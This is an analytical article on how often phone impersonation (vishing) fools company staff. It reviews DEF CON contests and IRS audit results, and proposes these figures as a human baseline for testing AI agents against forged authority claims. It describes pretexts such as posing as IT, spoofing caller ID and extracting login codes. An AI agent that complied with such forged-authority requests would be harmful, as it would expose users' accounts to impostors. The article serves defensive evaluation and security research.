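# How often phone impersonation works on company staff, and what baseline that gives for AI agents

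## What a vishing success rate measures

In vishing, short for voice phishing, a caller uses a false identity or story to get whoever answers the phone to reveal information or take an action. It is a form of social engineering, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password. Contest organisers, government auditors, academics and security firms have all made such calls to real staff and counted how many complied. Their results range from a few people in a hundred to nearly everyone. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the calls and between the people, but a good part of it arises because the testers counted different things as successes and divided them by different totals.

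The same figures are now also useful for testing AI agents, which have begun to do the work of support staff. People who test whether a false story fools an agent want to know how often it fools a person.

### An invented call

A bookkeeper at a furniture maker gets a call that her phone shows as coming from an internal extension. The caller is actually in another city and is using caller ID spoofing, which makes a call display a number other than the caller's own. He says he is Martin from IT, tells her that last night's update failed on several machines, and asks which web browser she uses. He then asks for her staff number, saying he needs it to find her machine. Next, he says the head of IT has cleared him to repair her account at once, and asks her to read out the six-digit code that is about to reach her phone. Finally, he asks her to approve a new device in her login settings.

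Martin and his failed update are the pretext, the false identity and story that make the requests seem normal. The pretext includes a forged authority claim. Martin falsely says that he works in IT and has the head of IT's permission, and is therefore entitled to what he asks for. Not every pretext includes such a claim. Dark Reading's *Successful Scammers Call After Lunch* describes a large set of commercial test calls in which some callers falsely said they had lost the organisation's address, but claimed no special right to an answer.

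Terms differ between sources. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, classifies voice phishing as "pretexting", its term for attacks in which someone interacts with the victim live.

### Who picks up

The bookkeeper is an ordinary employee who gets an unexpected call. Dealing with strangers is not her job, and she probably has no script for checking who they are. She can also hang up without doing much harm to anyone.

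A help desk differs because it supports the organisation's own staff, for example by resetting passwords. It expects calls from colleagues it has never met, so an impostor only has to sound like another colleague. A call centre answers customers' calls under a set procedure and usually has access to their accounts, so the impostor poses as a customer. Both kinds of team normally use an authentication challenge, a question or code that the caller must get right before staff will touch an account. The impostor therefore has to pass this check as well as persuade the person on the phone. But these staff are paid to help callers, and genuine callers complain when they are turned away.

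Criminals call all three. A joint advisory on the group known as Scattered Spider, from the FBI (2025) and partner agencies in several countries, describes members who posed as IT staff to get one-time passwords from employees, and as employees to get help desks to reset passwords. The Australian edition, from the country's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2025), also describes them persuading mobile carriers to move a victim's phone number to a SIM card the group controlled. The categories can overlap. In an alert about another group, UNC6040, the FBI reported that its callers commonly phoned companies' call centres while posing as IT support. Although the targets worked in call centres, the trick was the one Martin played on the bookkeeper, and the customer-authentication procedure would have had little relevance. Whom the caller pretends to be in relation to the person answering matters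 more than that person's job title.

Most published success rates concern ordinary employees called unexpectedly, which is the kind of test that commercial firms mainly sell. Social-Engineer, the firm behind the calls in Dark Reading's article, describes its services in its *2024 State of Vishing Report* (2024) as a way to test and educate a client's employees. *Vishing Drill*, a service description from the security company Secureworks, gives a typical scenario in which testers impersonate internal staff and call a list of people supplied by the client. This focus makes it difficult to compare AI agents with people, because an agent that resets passwords or changes customers' accounts does the work of a help desk or call centre, and the least has been published about staff in those jobs.

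### What counts as a success

A success rate is the number of compliant cases divided by the number of attempts, so testers must first define compliance. Martin made four requests. The browser is nearly harmless information, but the staff number is more sensitive because it may help him pass as the bookkeeper later. The six-digit code is a credential that gives him immediate access, and the new device is a change to the account that lets him return the next day. If the bookkeeper answers the first two questions but refuses to give the code, a tester who counts any disclosure would record the call as a success, while one who counts only credentials would record it as a failure.

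The commercial figures tend to pool disclosures of differing severity. Social-Engineer counted a "compromise" when a caller got at least a minimum amount of data, and Dark Reading reports 3,017 compromises that yielded 8,685 items, nearly three each. The items ranged from Social Security numbers to information on internal projects. A rate based on compromises therefore counts both calls that could have led to identity theft and calls that may have done the company very little harm.

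An academic experiment shows how far the choice can move a result even when the request never changes. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, had an automatic dialler ring 3,000 work phones at a US university and play a recorded message, which led up to a request for the last four digits of the listener's Social Security number. They could have reported any of these:

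| What counts as success | People | Share of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed 1 to continue after the false story | 256 | 8.5% |
| Keyed in at least one digit when asked for the number | 148 | 4.9% |
| Keyed in a digit and did not later say the scam had failed to convince them | 111 | 3.7% |
| Said outright that the scam had convinced them | 35 | 1.2% |

For ethical reasons, Tu and colleagues did not record which digits people pressed, and a few people later said they had entered false ones, so the 148 was too high. The 35 was too low because most people hung up before the survey question. The researchers settled on 111 and called these people "possibly tricked". Their choice was sensible and they argued for it openly, but the largest figure that this one batch of calls could support is still seven times the smallest.

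### What counts as an attempt

The denominator causes at least as much trouble. In a hypothetical test of one company, the testers dial 100 numbers and 40 people answer. Ten of them hang up or turn out to be the wrong person before the caller makes the request. The other 30 hear the request, and 12 comply.

| Denominator | Count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers dialled | 100 | 12% |
| Calls answered | 40 | 30% |
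| Requests heard | 30 | 40% |
| Organisations tested | 1 | 100% |

All four rates are correct. The 12% is the most relevant to a criminal deciding whether the calls are worth the time. The 40% is the best measure of people's judgement because it counts only reached targets, meaning people who answered and heard the request. It is also the natural rate to compare with an AI agent's, since an agent has no voicemail and receives every request. But some of the ten who dropped out may have hung up because they were suspicious, and if so, leaving them out makes the staff look more gullible than they are.

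The gap is just as wide in real data. Dark Reading reports that Social-Engineer's callers made 20,144 calls and spoke to somebody on 5,690 of them. The 3,017 compromises are 53% of the completed calls, which is the published ratio, and 15% of all calls made. The 3.7% from the university experiment is a share of numbers dialled, and the great majority of those calls went to voicemail. Comparing 3.7% with 53% would therefore mix two denominators, and it would also compare a recording with live callers who can improvise.

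A success rate per person is also different from a success rate per call. Secureworks tries each person on the client's list up to three times, names those it could not reach, and gives the client a pass/fail percentage for the whole exercise. It is unclear from its service description whether someone who never answered counts as a pass. Verizon calculates a rate for each campaign. Its median success rate for simulated attacks by phone, including text messages, is close to 2%, across only 35 campaigns. In that median, a test on 20 people would count as much as a test on 2,000.

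The organisation is the most dramatic denominator, because one compliant person is enough. If each reached target complies with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a caller who reaches $k$ of them gets at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 2% and $k$ at 100, the chance that at least one employee falls for the call is about 87%. The same staff can therefore give a success rate of one in fifty per employee and nearly nine in ten per company. A tester who reports that every client failed may be right, but that result shows very little about how a typical employee behaves.

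### How much a small test can establish

Many vishing tests are small. Secureworks' two standard packages cover up to 20 and up to 50 people. In tests this small, chance affects the measured success rate a good deal. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to show how much. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

The textbook method takes the observed rate $\hat p$ from $n$ attempts and adds and subtracts a margin:

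$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z \approx 1.96$$

This breaks down when everybody complies or nobody does. If 10 people out of 10 comply, $\hat p$ is 1, the term under the root is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if ten calls had settled the matter for good. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same failure in small tests of language models, and recommend either Bayesian intervals or one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The Wilson interval, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* sets out in full, is

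$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 10 out of 10, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is still zero, but the second term under the root survives. At the lower limit it exactly cancels the $z^2/2n$ in front, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}=\frac{n}{n+z^2}=\frac{10}{10+3.84}\approx 0.72$$

Ten successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate of only about 72%. If the true rate were 90%, ten straight successes would occur about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). At 72%, they would occur about 4% of the time, which is close to the limit of what one would attribute to luck.

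Some of the most quoted claims in the field come without a count of calls. Stephanie Carruthers, who runs mock attacks for IBM, told Kosinski in *Scam (increasingly) likely* that her team's attempts to get help desks to reset an employee's password had been "successful every single time". This is one of the few public statements about help desks, but its strength depends on the number of tests. A perfect record would put the lower limit at 44% after three tests and at 95% after 73. Dark Reading's 100% success rate for calls about open enrolment, the yearly window for choosing workplace benefits, also comes without a count.

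Results in the middle of the range are no more precise. The invented test's result of 12 out of 30 gives an interval from 25% to 58%. If the calls succeed on 10 of a client's 20 employees, the client learns that the true rate is between 30% and 70%.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that each attempt is independent. If the same caller tries the same pretext on twenty people at one client, a story that sounds false to one will probably sound false to the others, so the calls don't give twenty independent results. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard corrections for this clustering also fail when there are few data. No interval accounts for possible differences between companies that pay for a vishing test and companies that don't.

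### Why put a human figure beside an agent's score

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act on accounts, files or messages as well as talk. Suppose a company plans to let one handle password resets, and in testing it accepts 3 of 20 forged claims of authority, or 15%. If the help-desk staff who now do the job would have accepted eight, the agent is probably an improvement, but if they would have accepted none, it would introduce a new security weakness. To interpret the agent's score, evaluators therefore want a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task.

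*Measuring Progress Toward AGI: A Cognitive Framework* (2026), a general scheme for comparing AI with people, requires that both do the same task with the same instructions, response format and tools. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should disclose any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human comparison. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found existing baselines often had small or convenience samples, different test items for humans and models, and no reported uncertainty. Vishing figures are especially likely to have such problems, because nobody collected them for comparison with AI.

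The human success rate may also be the wrong baseline for agents altogether. A caller who fails with one employee has to find another and risks someone raising the alarm in between, whereas an attacker may be able to try an agent hundreds of times, and wording that works once may work on every copy. With $k$ in the hundreds, the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^k$, approaches 1 even for a $p$ that would be low for a person. An agent could therefore comply no more often per call than employees do and still be easier to compromise. Small tests can easily miss this risk. If an agent refuses ten forged claims out of ten, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 28% by the same Wilson formula.

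## The DEF CON phone contests, 2010 to 2026

In 2010 DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, began hosting a contest called Social Engineering Capture the Flag. Contestants sat in a soundproof booth and phoned real companies while an audience listened. A successor contest with much the same format still runs. The original organisers published detailed reports covering hundreds of calls to some of the largest companies in the United States. But they did not publish how many people heard each request and how many complied, so nobody can work out a proper success rate from the reports.

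### From application to booth

Social-Engineer, the firm whose commercial test calls Dark Reading described, organised the contests. Its *The DEF CON 24 Social Engineering Capture the Flag Report* (2016) covers the seventh contest from start to finish. The firm picked 14 contestants from more than 150 applicants, partly based on a 90-second video, and randomly assigned each one a company. Some contestants tested security for a living, but many had never made such a call. The targets that year were large information security companies, including Symantec, Cisco and RSA. Social-Engineer had asked for companies to volunteer, as it had in earlier years, but none did, so the targets had no warning.

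Each contestant then had three weeks to research the company from public sources, such as LinkedIn profiles, job adverts and photographs that employees had posted, without contacting anyone who worked there. Contestants used this research to write a report, which also earned points, and to compile a list of phone numbers to try. At the conference, each contestant had 25 minutes in the booth and could make as many calls as time allowed. All contestants could spoof their caller ID. Three judges scored the calls as they happened. Nobody could check the scores against a recording, because Nevada law requires both parties to consent to being recorded, and asking for consent would have revealed the deception.

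Points came from flags, the predefined items that contestants tried to obtain. The 2016 list had 30 of them, and an answer obtained by phone earned twice as much as the same answer found online. These are some of the phone values:

| Flag | Points |
|---|---|
| Whether the company blocks websites | 4 |
| How long the employee has worked there | 6 |
| Whether there is a cafeteria | 8 |
| Which antivirus program the company uses | 10 |
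| What type of badge opens the doors | 16 |
| Which version of the web browser the employee has | 16 |
| Employee opens a web address that the caller supplies | 26 |

The web address was the only flag that required the employee to do something besides talk. The address was harmless in the contest, but a criminal could use the same request to install malicious software.

The rules barred contestants from collecting passwords, Social Security numbers or card details. Social-Engineer left out companies in government, education, health care and finance, and it forbade threats and extreme fear. In 2016 the judges interrupted one call because they thought it had badly frightened an employee, and made the contestant call back to put things right. Dark Reading's *Social Engineers Successfully Gather Info*, an account of the first contest, adds that contestants could not pose as police, a government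 agency or a legal entity. The contest would have allowed Martin's question to the bookkeeper about her browser but barred the one about her login code.

Contestants could make milder false claims of authority. *The DEF CON 23 Social Engineering Capture The Flag Report* (Fincher and Hadnagy, 2015) found that most successful pretexts involved posing as a colleague from IT or human resources. Contestants who used the authority of that position without overdoing it did particularly well.

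### Why the points give no success rate

The 2016 contest produced 160 completed calls to 14 companies, and those calls earned 4,352 points. Contestants also obtained every applicable flag at least once, but this is weak evidence of poor corporate security because the tally covers all 14 companies together and combines flags from calls with flags from online research. For example, the caterer flag counted if one contestant found the name of one company's caterer on a website.

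The points are also hard to interpret. Contestants chose which flags to pursue, so a flag that few obtained may have been well guarded or just awkward to ask about. Contestants could also score the same flag again with each new person. In Social-Engineer's example, a contestant who persuades three employees to open the web address collects 78 points. The phone values of all 30 flags add up to 276, yet the average contestant scored 311. A high total could therefore come from one employee who revealed nearly everything or from many employees who each answered a few easy questions.

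The denominator is missing too. Fourteen slots of 25 minutes come to 350 minutes, so 160 calls would have averaged a little over two minutes each, including dialling and waiting. It is unclear what counted as a "completed" call, but at that pace many can't have been real conversations. The term also seems to have changed meaning over the years. *Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results* (Hadnagy and Maxwell, 2012) lists 18 completed calls by 20 contestants, although each contestant could make several. A whole session in the booth apparently counted as one call.

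In 2016, two contestants obtained no flags by phone because nobody answered their calls. The organisers still ranked all 14 companies from the lowest score to the highest and treated a low score as a good performance, so a company could have looked well defended only because its staff had left early for the weekend.

Social-Engineer rules out statistical comparison between years because the populations and sample sizes differ. The format also kept changing. There was no spoofing in 2010, two contestants called each company in 2012, and Social-Engineer's *2018 Social Engineering Capture The Flag Report* (2018) covers 20 companies across two conferences. The two most similar contests, 2015 and 2016, used the same flags with the same values, but the average call score fell from 564 to 311. The organisers suggested that the 2016 contestants had more trouble getting anybody on the phone, so the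 drop does not necessarily mean that the security companies called in 2016 resisted vishing better than the telecoms companies called in 2015.

Industry rankings are no steadier. According to Dark Reading (2012), Walmart went from the toughest target in 2011 to the worst performer a year later. Shell and Mobil together gave up only five points in 2012, and Hadnagy and Maxwell speculated that oil companies trained their staff better. But only three contestants called the two companies, and Hadnagy and Maxwell describe the caller's skill and the luck of who answers as the "X factor".

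That factor could be very large. The 2012 contest pitted ten men against ten women, and the men won by 2,329.5 points to 1,675, which surprised the organisers. One contestant captured every flag, and he must have been a man because no woman obtained the flag for disk encryption. A full set was worth 283 points, so he alone could account for more than 40% of the gap between the men's and women's totals.

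### Refusals in the first contest

For the 2010 contest, *Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results* (Hadnagy, Aharoni and O'Gorman, 2010) reports 135 calls to 15 companies, during which 11 employees put up resistance. The 135 are calls made, and some contestants failed to reach the people they wanted, so the figures don't show that 92% of employees complied. Many employees wanted to help but didn't know the answers, which Hadnagy and colleagues call a bigger obstacle than resistance. One woman offered to go and look at her manager's computer. The count of 11 also overstates resistance, since it includes people who were merely impatient with a survey.

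The calls are better evidence about organisations than about individual employees. A refusal from one employee rarely protected the company, because the contestant could ring somebody else. At one company, employees resisted on three calls in a row before the next person gave the contestant the flags. Dark Reading reports that two employees at a large retailer turned a contestant away, one saying the questions sounded "fishy", before a third at another location answered them. Fourteen of the 15 companies gave up at least one flag, which is what one would expect with enough calls even if most employees refused.

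Later contests showed that a company can break this pattern if its staff talk to each other. In 2015, employees at one company readily opened the web address during the first few calls and then began to refuse. In 2016, a company warned all its staff in a bulletin that it was under attack from DEF CON. Individual employees also used simple checks that year. One looked for the contestant in the staff directory and refused to go on when the name was missing. Another looked up the business the contestant claimed to represent and found that it didn't exist.

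### The web address

The best-known result from 2010 is how often contestants persuaded employees to open a web page. Hadnagy and colleagues reported that this worked at 87% of targeted organisations, whereas Dark Reading reported that every employee who was given the address visited it. Both can be right, because the 87% is a share of companies (13 of 15) rather than of employees. One of the other two companies gave up no flags, and the contestant assigned to the second may never have made the request.

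*Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results* (Hadnagy and O'Gorman, 2011) reports another perfect record the following year, when everyone who was asked to open the page did so or tried to. In a couple of cases the company's filtering software blocked it. Hadnagy and O'Gorman counted these employees as willing, which is fair as a measure of people's judgement, but the attack would still have failed at that point.

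In 2012 the web address request again worked on everyone who was asked, and this time Hadnagy and Maxwell also published how many contestants captured each flag. Six of the 20 contestants captured this one. The success rate was therefore 30% per contestant but 100% per person asked, because the other 14 contestants never made the request.

The 100% figure has no published count. If the six contestants asked one person each, the lower limit of the Wilson interval is 61%. Selection is also a problem, because contestants decided when to ask. Successful ones often worked up from small requests to large ones, so an employee who would have refused to visit the web address might already have hung up over the antivirus question. Hadnagy gave some evidence against this when he told Dark Reading that even people who were "staunch in not answering questions" would go to the page when the caller asked.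 Selection probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the safest conclusion is that compliance was high among a small number of people who had stayed on the line long enough to be asked.

### The coin toss over caller ID

In 2015 the organisers had each scheduled contestant toss a coin at the start of the session to decide whether they could spoof the caller ID. Only one of the four contestants with the highest call scores had won the right to spoof. Fincher and Hadnagy concluded that spoofing had very little relation to success, and suggested that it may do more for the caller's confidence than for the target's compliance.

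This is an interesting hypothesis, but the contest was far too small to establish it. Four of the 14 contestants failed to turn up and the organisers replaced two of them with volunteers from the audience, which left 12 callers. The two volunteers were allowed to spoof without a toss, as compensation for the short notice, so at most ten callers were randomised. Suppose that six of the 12 could spoof and that it made no difference whatsoever. The chance that no more than one of them would finish in the top four is

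$$\frac{\binom{6}{0}\binom{6}{4}+\binom{6}{1}\binom{6}{3}}{\binom{12}{4}}=\frac{15+120}{495}\approx 0.27$$

A result like the one in 2015 would therefore occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. It is just as hard to rule out a real benefit from spoofing, since differences in skill between a professional and an audience member could easily hide a moderate advantage.

The 2010 contest also offers a little support for the hypothesis. Nobody spoofed a number that year and some contestants posed as colleagues, yet only one employee questioned the number on the display. If staff rarely look at the number, faking it can't help much. Controlled experiments that vary the displayed number over many more calls give better evidence.

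### Chris Kirsch and the scripted lines

Chris Kirsch, who works in marketing, competed in 2016 and 2017. In Social-Engineer's *SEVillage*, a history of the contest's first decade, he recalls that his first target was a firewall company and that his slot fell on a Saturday afternoon, when only the technical support line was staffed. He expected strict procedures and a long queue there, so he called employees' personal mobile phones, spoofing the headquarters' number. Nobody answered, and he scored zero on his calls. In 2017 he obtained every flag in a single call and won.

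None of the firewall company's staff heard a request, so that zero isn't evidence of good security. The perfect call could mislead in the other direction, because it came from the winner of a contest that selects for such calls. It shows that one employee, on one day, would tell a very well-prepared stranger everything on the list.

Kirsch repeated his reason for avoiding technical support when he and Rachel Tobac, who finished second three times in a row, gave advice to future contestants. They recommended choosing numbers that somebody will answer, but strongly preferring employees who don't follow a strict process. They considered technical support and customer service bad choices because it is harder to get these employees "away from their script onto your script".

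If contestants follow this advice, the contest undersamples call centres. Callers avoid them because they expect to do badly there, so the successes that audiences see come disproportionately from people without a procedure to follow. The contest therefore does little to fill the gap in published evidence about the staff whose work AI agents would take over.

The early contests are hard to reconcile with the idea that a script protects call centre employees. In 2010 most of the successful calls went to call centres, and in 2011 support and customer service took more calls than shops or sales offices did. Hadnagy and O'Gorman thought that companies with large call centres were the weakest of all. This is partly because call centres nearly always answer the phone, and Hadnagy and Maxwell point out that on a Saturday the customer service line may be the only way to reach a company. But that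 doesn't explain why the employees also answered the callers' questions.

The most likely explanation is that the contestants wanted details, such as vending machines or browser versions, that a call centre's procedure for checking customers is unlikely to mention. The 2010 contestants used small talk to draw staff off their scripts. When an employee asked for a staff number, the more experienced callers changed the subject or acted as if they hadn't heard, and employees very rarely asked again. But when a contestant had prepared poorly, a request for a staff number, a postcode or an email address sometimes ended the call.

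Call-centre staff would chat to a stranger about their workplace, and a simple authentication challenge stopped some callers but not others. The contests offer almost no evidence on whether the same staff would have let an impostor into a customer's account, because no flag required callers to get into one.

### The successor contest

The Social Engineering Community now runs the contest. Its organisers are JC Carruthers and Stephanie Carruthers, the IBM tester who reported a perfect record against help desks. The 2024 event was their third, according to McKay in *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks*. DEF CON's announcement, *SEC Vishing Competition*, describes teams of one to three people, and each team now gets 22 minutes in the booth. Coaches help the teams prepare, and Stephanie Carruthers told the privacy company DeleteMe that teams spend hundreds of hours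 on research and practice. That is far more effort than most people who call employees will have made.

The restrictions are much like the old ones. Teams may not ask for credentials or personal identifiers, use fear, or pose as outside authorities such as the police. The organisers don't warn the companies beforehand, and they don't debrief them afterwards, to protect the employees who answered the calls.

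McKay reports that the group issues data-driven reports on the results, and that two academics listened behind the scenes in 2024 to collect data. This work could supply the denominators that the older reports lack, but McKay's article quotes no success rate from it. The example Stephanie Carruthers gives is about the online research, specifically which tools the competitors used and what they found with them.

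The closest thing to a success rate for the successor contest is a spectator's impression. In *Vishing*, an article about the 2025 event, Wintermeyer estimates that about 30% of calls ended quickly without result, while the other 70% produced something useful. Eleven teams competed that year, targeting large companies with many branches. Wintermeyer watched the contest and is a helpful witness to how the calls went, but the 70% is not based on a tally. It also seems to leave out the weaker teams' calls that ended on hold or in voicemail, and a single answer about the browser may have been enough to count a call as a success.

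Counting flags can be a crude measure, as one call from 2025 shows. A Southwest Airlines employee who had taken several training courses answered freely at first. After a few questions he realised he had said too much, ended the call and raised the alarm. A tally of flags would record the call as a success for the caller, although the employee's company learned of the attack from the same call.

The best pretexts that year used details that only an insider would seem to know. One caller posed as the assistant manager of a fast-food branch, gave what sounded like its internal branch number and said that the branch had run out of cheese, which happened there regularly. Another found photographs of staff badges that employees had posted on Instagram, and used a valid employee number from one of them to get through the company's automated phone menu under a false name. This is one of the few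 known cases in the contest's history of a caller passing an authentication challenge with correct information. The 2025 event also had separate rounds for AI callers.

At DEF CON 34 in August 2026, human callers again phoned large companies, and some tried customer service, recruiting and physical security. OneSource's *What DEF CON 34's social engineering challenge revealed about trust, training*, written by someone who watched, describes callers who posed as auditors, new employees and business partners. They asked whether the company used AI, which application staff used to message each other, and whom an employee should contact about a lost laptop. The last answer would help someone impersonate an employee to the help desk. Some of the people who answered explained their security training to the caller, including the rule against giving out sensitive information, and then described how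 their company handled stolen computers. OneSource does not say how many did so or how many refused.

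## False authority by phone: tax officials and hospital nurses

The DEF CON rules barred contestants from asking for passwords, but auditors who phoned employees of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), asked for working logins and counted how many they got. In the 1960s, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues ran a similar test on hospital nurses, in which a caller claimed to be a doctor and ordered an overdose for a patient. The callers in both tests claimed a role at the target's workplace and asked for something the rules forbade.

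Results varied widely when the two tests were repeated. Compliance among IRS employees fell from 71% to 35% and then rose to 60%. Among nurses, 21 out of 22 complied in the original experiment and two out of 18 in a later one. A human baseline based on nearly the same call could therefore be very high or fairly low.

### The help desk that wasn't

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) is an independent office that audits the IRS. In testimony to Congress, TIGTA (2002) described phoning 100 employees while posing as the IT help desk. The callers asked for help with a fictitious network problem by temporarily changing a password to one the callers had made up. Seventy-one agreed.

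The auditors repeated the test in December 2004, this time asking employees to give their login name as well as change their password. According to TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005), 35 out of 100 did both. TIGTA (2007) stated in a half-yearly report to Congress that 61 of 102 complied in a third round, in a group that included managers and a contractor.

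| Test | Complied | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | 71 of 100 | 71% | 61% to 79% |
| December 2004 | 35 of 100 | 35% | 26% to 45% |
| 2007 | 61 of 102 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

These figures are better than most in the field because TIGTA published both the successes and the attempts, and because compliance meant one specific and serious action, about as dangerous as reading Martin the six-digit code. TIGTA describes the 100 people in 2001 as employees "contacted", so the rates are probably close to the share of people reached who complied.

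IRS rules barred employees from revealing a password to anyone, whatever that person's position, and from accepting a new one unless it came in a sealed envelope. Even a genuine help desk worker had no right to what the auditors asked for, so employees could safely refuse every caller without working out who was an impostor. The tests therefore could not produce a false refusal, which means turning away a genuine caller with a legitimate request. A real help desk has a harder problem, because most people who ask for a password reset are entitled to one, and refusing them keeps them from working.

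### From 100 employees to the whole agency

TIGTA chose its 2004 sample from 68,083 employees who had network access and worked outside the IT and security departments. The selection was "judgmental", meaning that auditors picked people by hand instead of at random. TIGTA settled on 100 people to match the 2001 test and to finish the calls in a day or two. The Wilson interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, so it can't correct for any bias in whom the auditors picked. *IRS employees fall for faux password scam*, in the trade magazine FCW, reports that the 2007 sample came from across the agency's business units and regions. That spread makes a badly lopsided sample less likely, but it doesn't protect against bias as well as random selection would.

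The Senate Finance Committee's memo to reporters, *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*, was less cautious. It applied the 60% to the agency's 100,000 employees and contractors and concluded that "almost 60,000" were susceptible to hackers. Even a perfectly random sample of 102 would have supported only a range of about 50,000 to 69,000.

The word "hackers" was also an exaggeration. In its 2005 report, TIGTA noted that the agency's strong defences against outside connections reduced what an outsider could do with a stolen login. It was more worried about a disgruntled employee, who would already be inside the network and know the systems, and could use the same phone call to get a colleague's access.

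### Why they changed their passwords

In 2004 the auditors asked the 35 people who had complied why they did so. Some did not know about social engineering or the password rules. Some were happy to help in any way once they heard the call came from IT, and some were having network trouble at the time, which matched the caller's story.

Others acted on their doubts but still complied. Several looked for the caller's name in the IRS address book, couldn't find it because the auditors had invented it, and changed the password anyway. In the 2016 DEF CON contest, an employee who made the same check refused to continue when the name was missing. Looking up a caller helps only if the employee ends the call when the name can't be found. Other IRS employees hesitated and asked their managers, who approved helping the caller.

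The employees in 2007 gave similar answers and one new one. InformationWeek's *Easily Tricked, IRS Employees Fail Password Audit* reports that some did not think changing a password was the same as disclosing it. The effect was the same, since the caller knew the new password, but the mistake is understandable. Security training usually warns people against telling anyone their password, and the auditors asked them to change it instead.

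TIGTA didn't say how many employees gave each reason, and people who have just learned that they failed a test may be looking for excuses. Still, the reasons suggest more than one problem. A reminder could help an employee who has never heard of the rule. But after the auditors revealed the 2004 test, some managers and employees admitted that they had shared a password knowing they weren't supposed to, and another reminder seems less likely to help them.

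### Did the training work?

TIGTA called the 2004 result an improvement of about 50% and mentioned progress in its report's title. In 2007 it wrote that the IRS's corrective actions "have not been effective", as quoted by InformationWeek. Neither judgement follows from the numbers alone, because all the employees were exposed to roughly the same awareness efforts, with no untrained group for comparison.

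Chance is a poor explanation for the low figure in 2004, because its interval overlaps with neither of the others. The difference between 2001 and 2007 is less certain, because a gap of 11 points or more would occur about one time in ten even if the true rate were the same in both years. The simplest description of the series is therefore two high results and an unusually low one in 2004, which still needs an explanation.

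Two differences between the tests probably don't explain why the 2004 calls succeeded less often than the 2001 calls. A contractor helped with the 2001 calls, and an experienced caller may have been more persuasive than the auditors who called in 2004. The 2004 callers also asked for a login name, which gave people another reason to refuse. But auditors also made the 2007 calls and asked for a login name, and they succeeded 60% of the time.

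The IRS held a Computer Security Awareness Week from 29 November to 3 December 2004, and the auditors made their calls in December, so they may have caught employees at their most alert. If so, the campaign did work, but the 35% reflects its effect at its peak and is a poor guide to an ordinary month. The only evidence for this is the timing, however, and testing whether the effect of training fades would take experiments that randomly assign people to training.

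The series gives some reason to doubt that reminders are enough. Within two days of the 2004 test, the head of security at the IRS emailed all employees about suspicious calls, and a fuller explanation followed a week later. The agency then added social engineering to its compulsory annual training and planned to send notices with employees' pay statements. More than half of the people called in 2007 still changed their passwords. Compliance might have been higher without the reminders, but it was still high enough to let an attacker in.

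Security specialist Schneier (2005), in *Social Engineering and the IRS*, drew a different lesson from the 2004 test. He thought two-factor authentication, which requires a code or device as well as the password, would greatly reduce the problem. The 35 logins would not have been enough by themselves, but the caller could still have asked for the code too, as Martin did with the bookkeeper and as the FBI says Scattered Spider's callers do.

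### Eight people out of 102

An employee who reports a call can protect everyone the caller has yet to ring, not just one account. In the 2007 audit, only eight of the 102 employees contacted anyone about the call, a reporting rate of 8% (interval 4% to 15%). The eight include people who only wanted to check that the call was genuine. HotHardware's *IRS Vulnerable To Social Engineering* quotes the audit's list of contacts that counted, which included the audit team itself and TIGTA's investigators. IRS security rules required all 102 employees to report the call, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA* (2007).

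Forty-one people had refused the request. Even if all eight reports came from this group, at least 33 of them told nobody. Measured only by the caller's success rate, these calls would still count as good results.

The formula for an attacker's chance of at least one success also gives the defender's chance of at least one report. If each employee independently reports with a probability of 8 in 102, the chance that somebody has raised the alarm after ten calls is

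$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{8}{102}\right)^{10}\approx 0.56$$

At the 2007 success rate, the caller would have about six working logins by then, on average. Reporting at this level could help the agency limit the damage, but probably wouldn't prevent it.

Employees also contacted the audit manager and the agency's incident response centre during and after the 2004 calls. TIGTA did not publish how many, so readers can't tell whether reporting got better or worse as compliance went up.

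After the 2007 test, TIGTA recommended that the IRS remind employees to report such calls and that its business units emphasise disciplining staff for careless security violations. These two recommendations may work against each other. An employee who realises soon after hanging up that the call was a trick is well placed to report it, but under a disciplinary policy she would be reporting herself. An organisation could therefore lose reports like that of the Southwest Airlines employee at DEF CON, who raised the alarm after answering several questions.

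A report also has to reach the next person who picks up the phone. Accounting Today's *Fraudsters file false quarterly returns to steal tax refunds* describes a more recent failure at the IRS, in which criminals sought tax information they needed for a fraud. Employees had recorded the fraudsters' first requests in the account notes. TIGTA concluded that colleagues who handled later requests might have withheld the information if they had read those notes. TIGTA's *Authenticating Callers’ Identity on Business and Practitioner Telephone Lines* (2025) calls for stronger checks on callers to the lines for businesses and tax professionals. This call centre work is much closer to what an AI agent might do than the jobs of the employees in the password tests. But these were crimes, not tests, so there is no count of attempts from which to calculate a success rate.

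### Dr Smith orders an overdose

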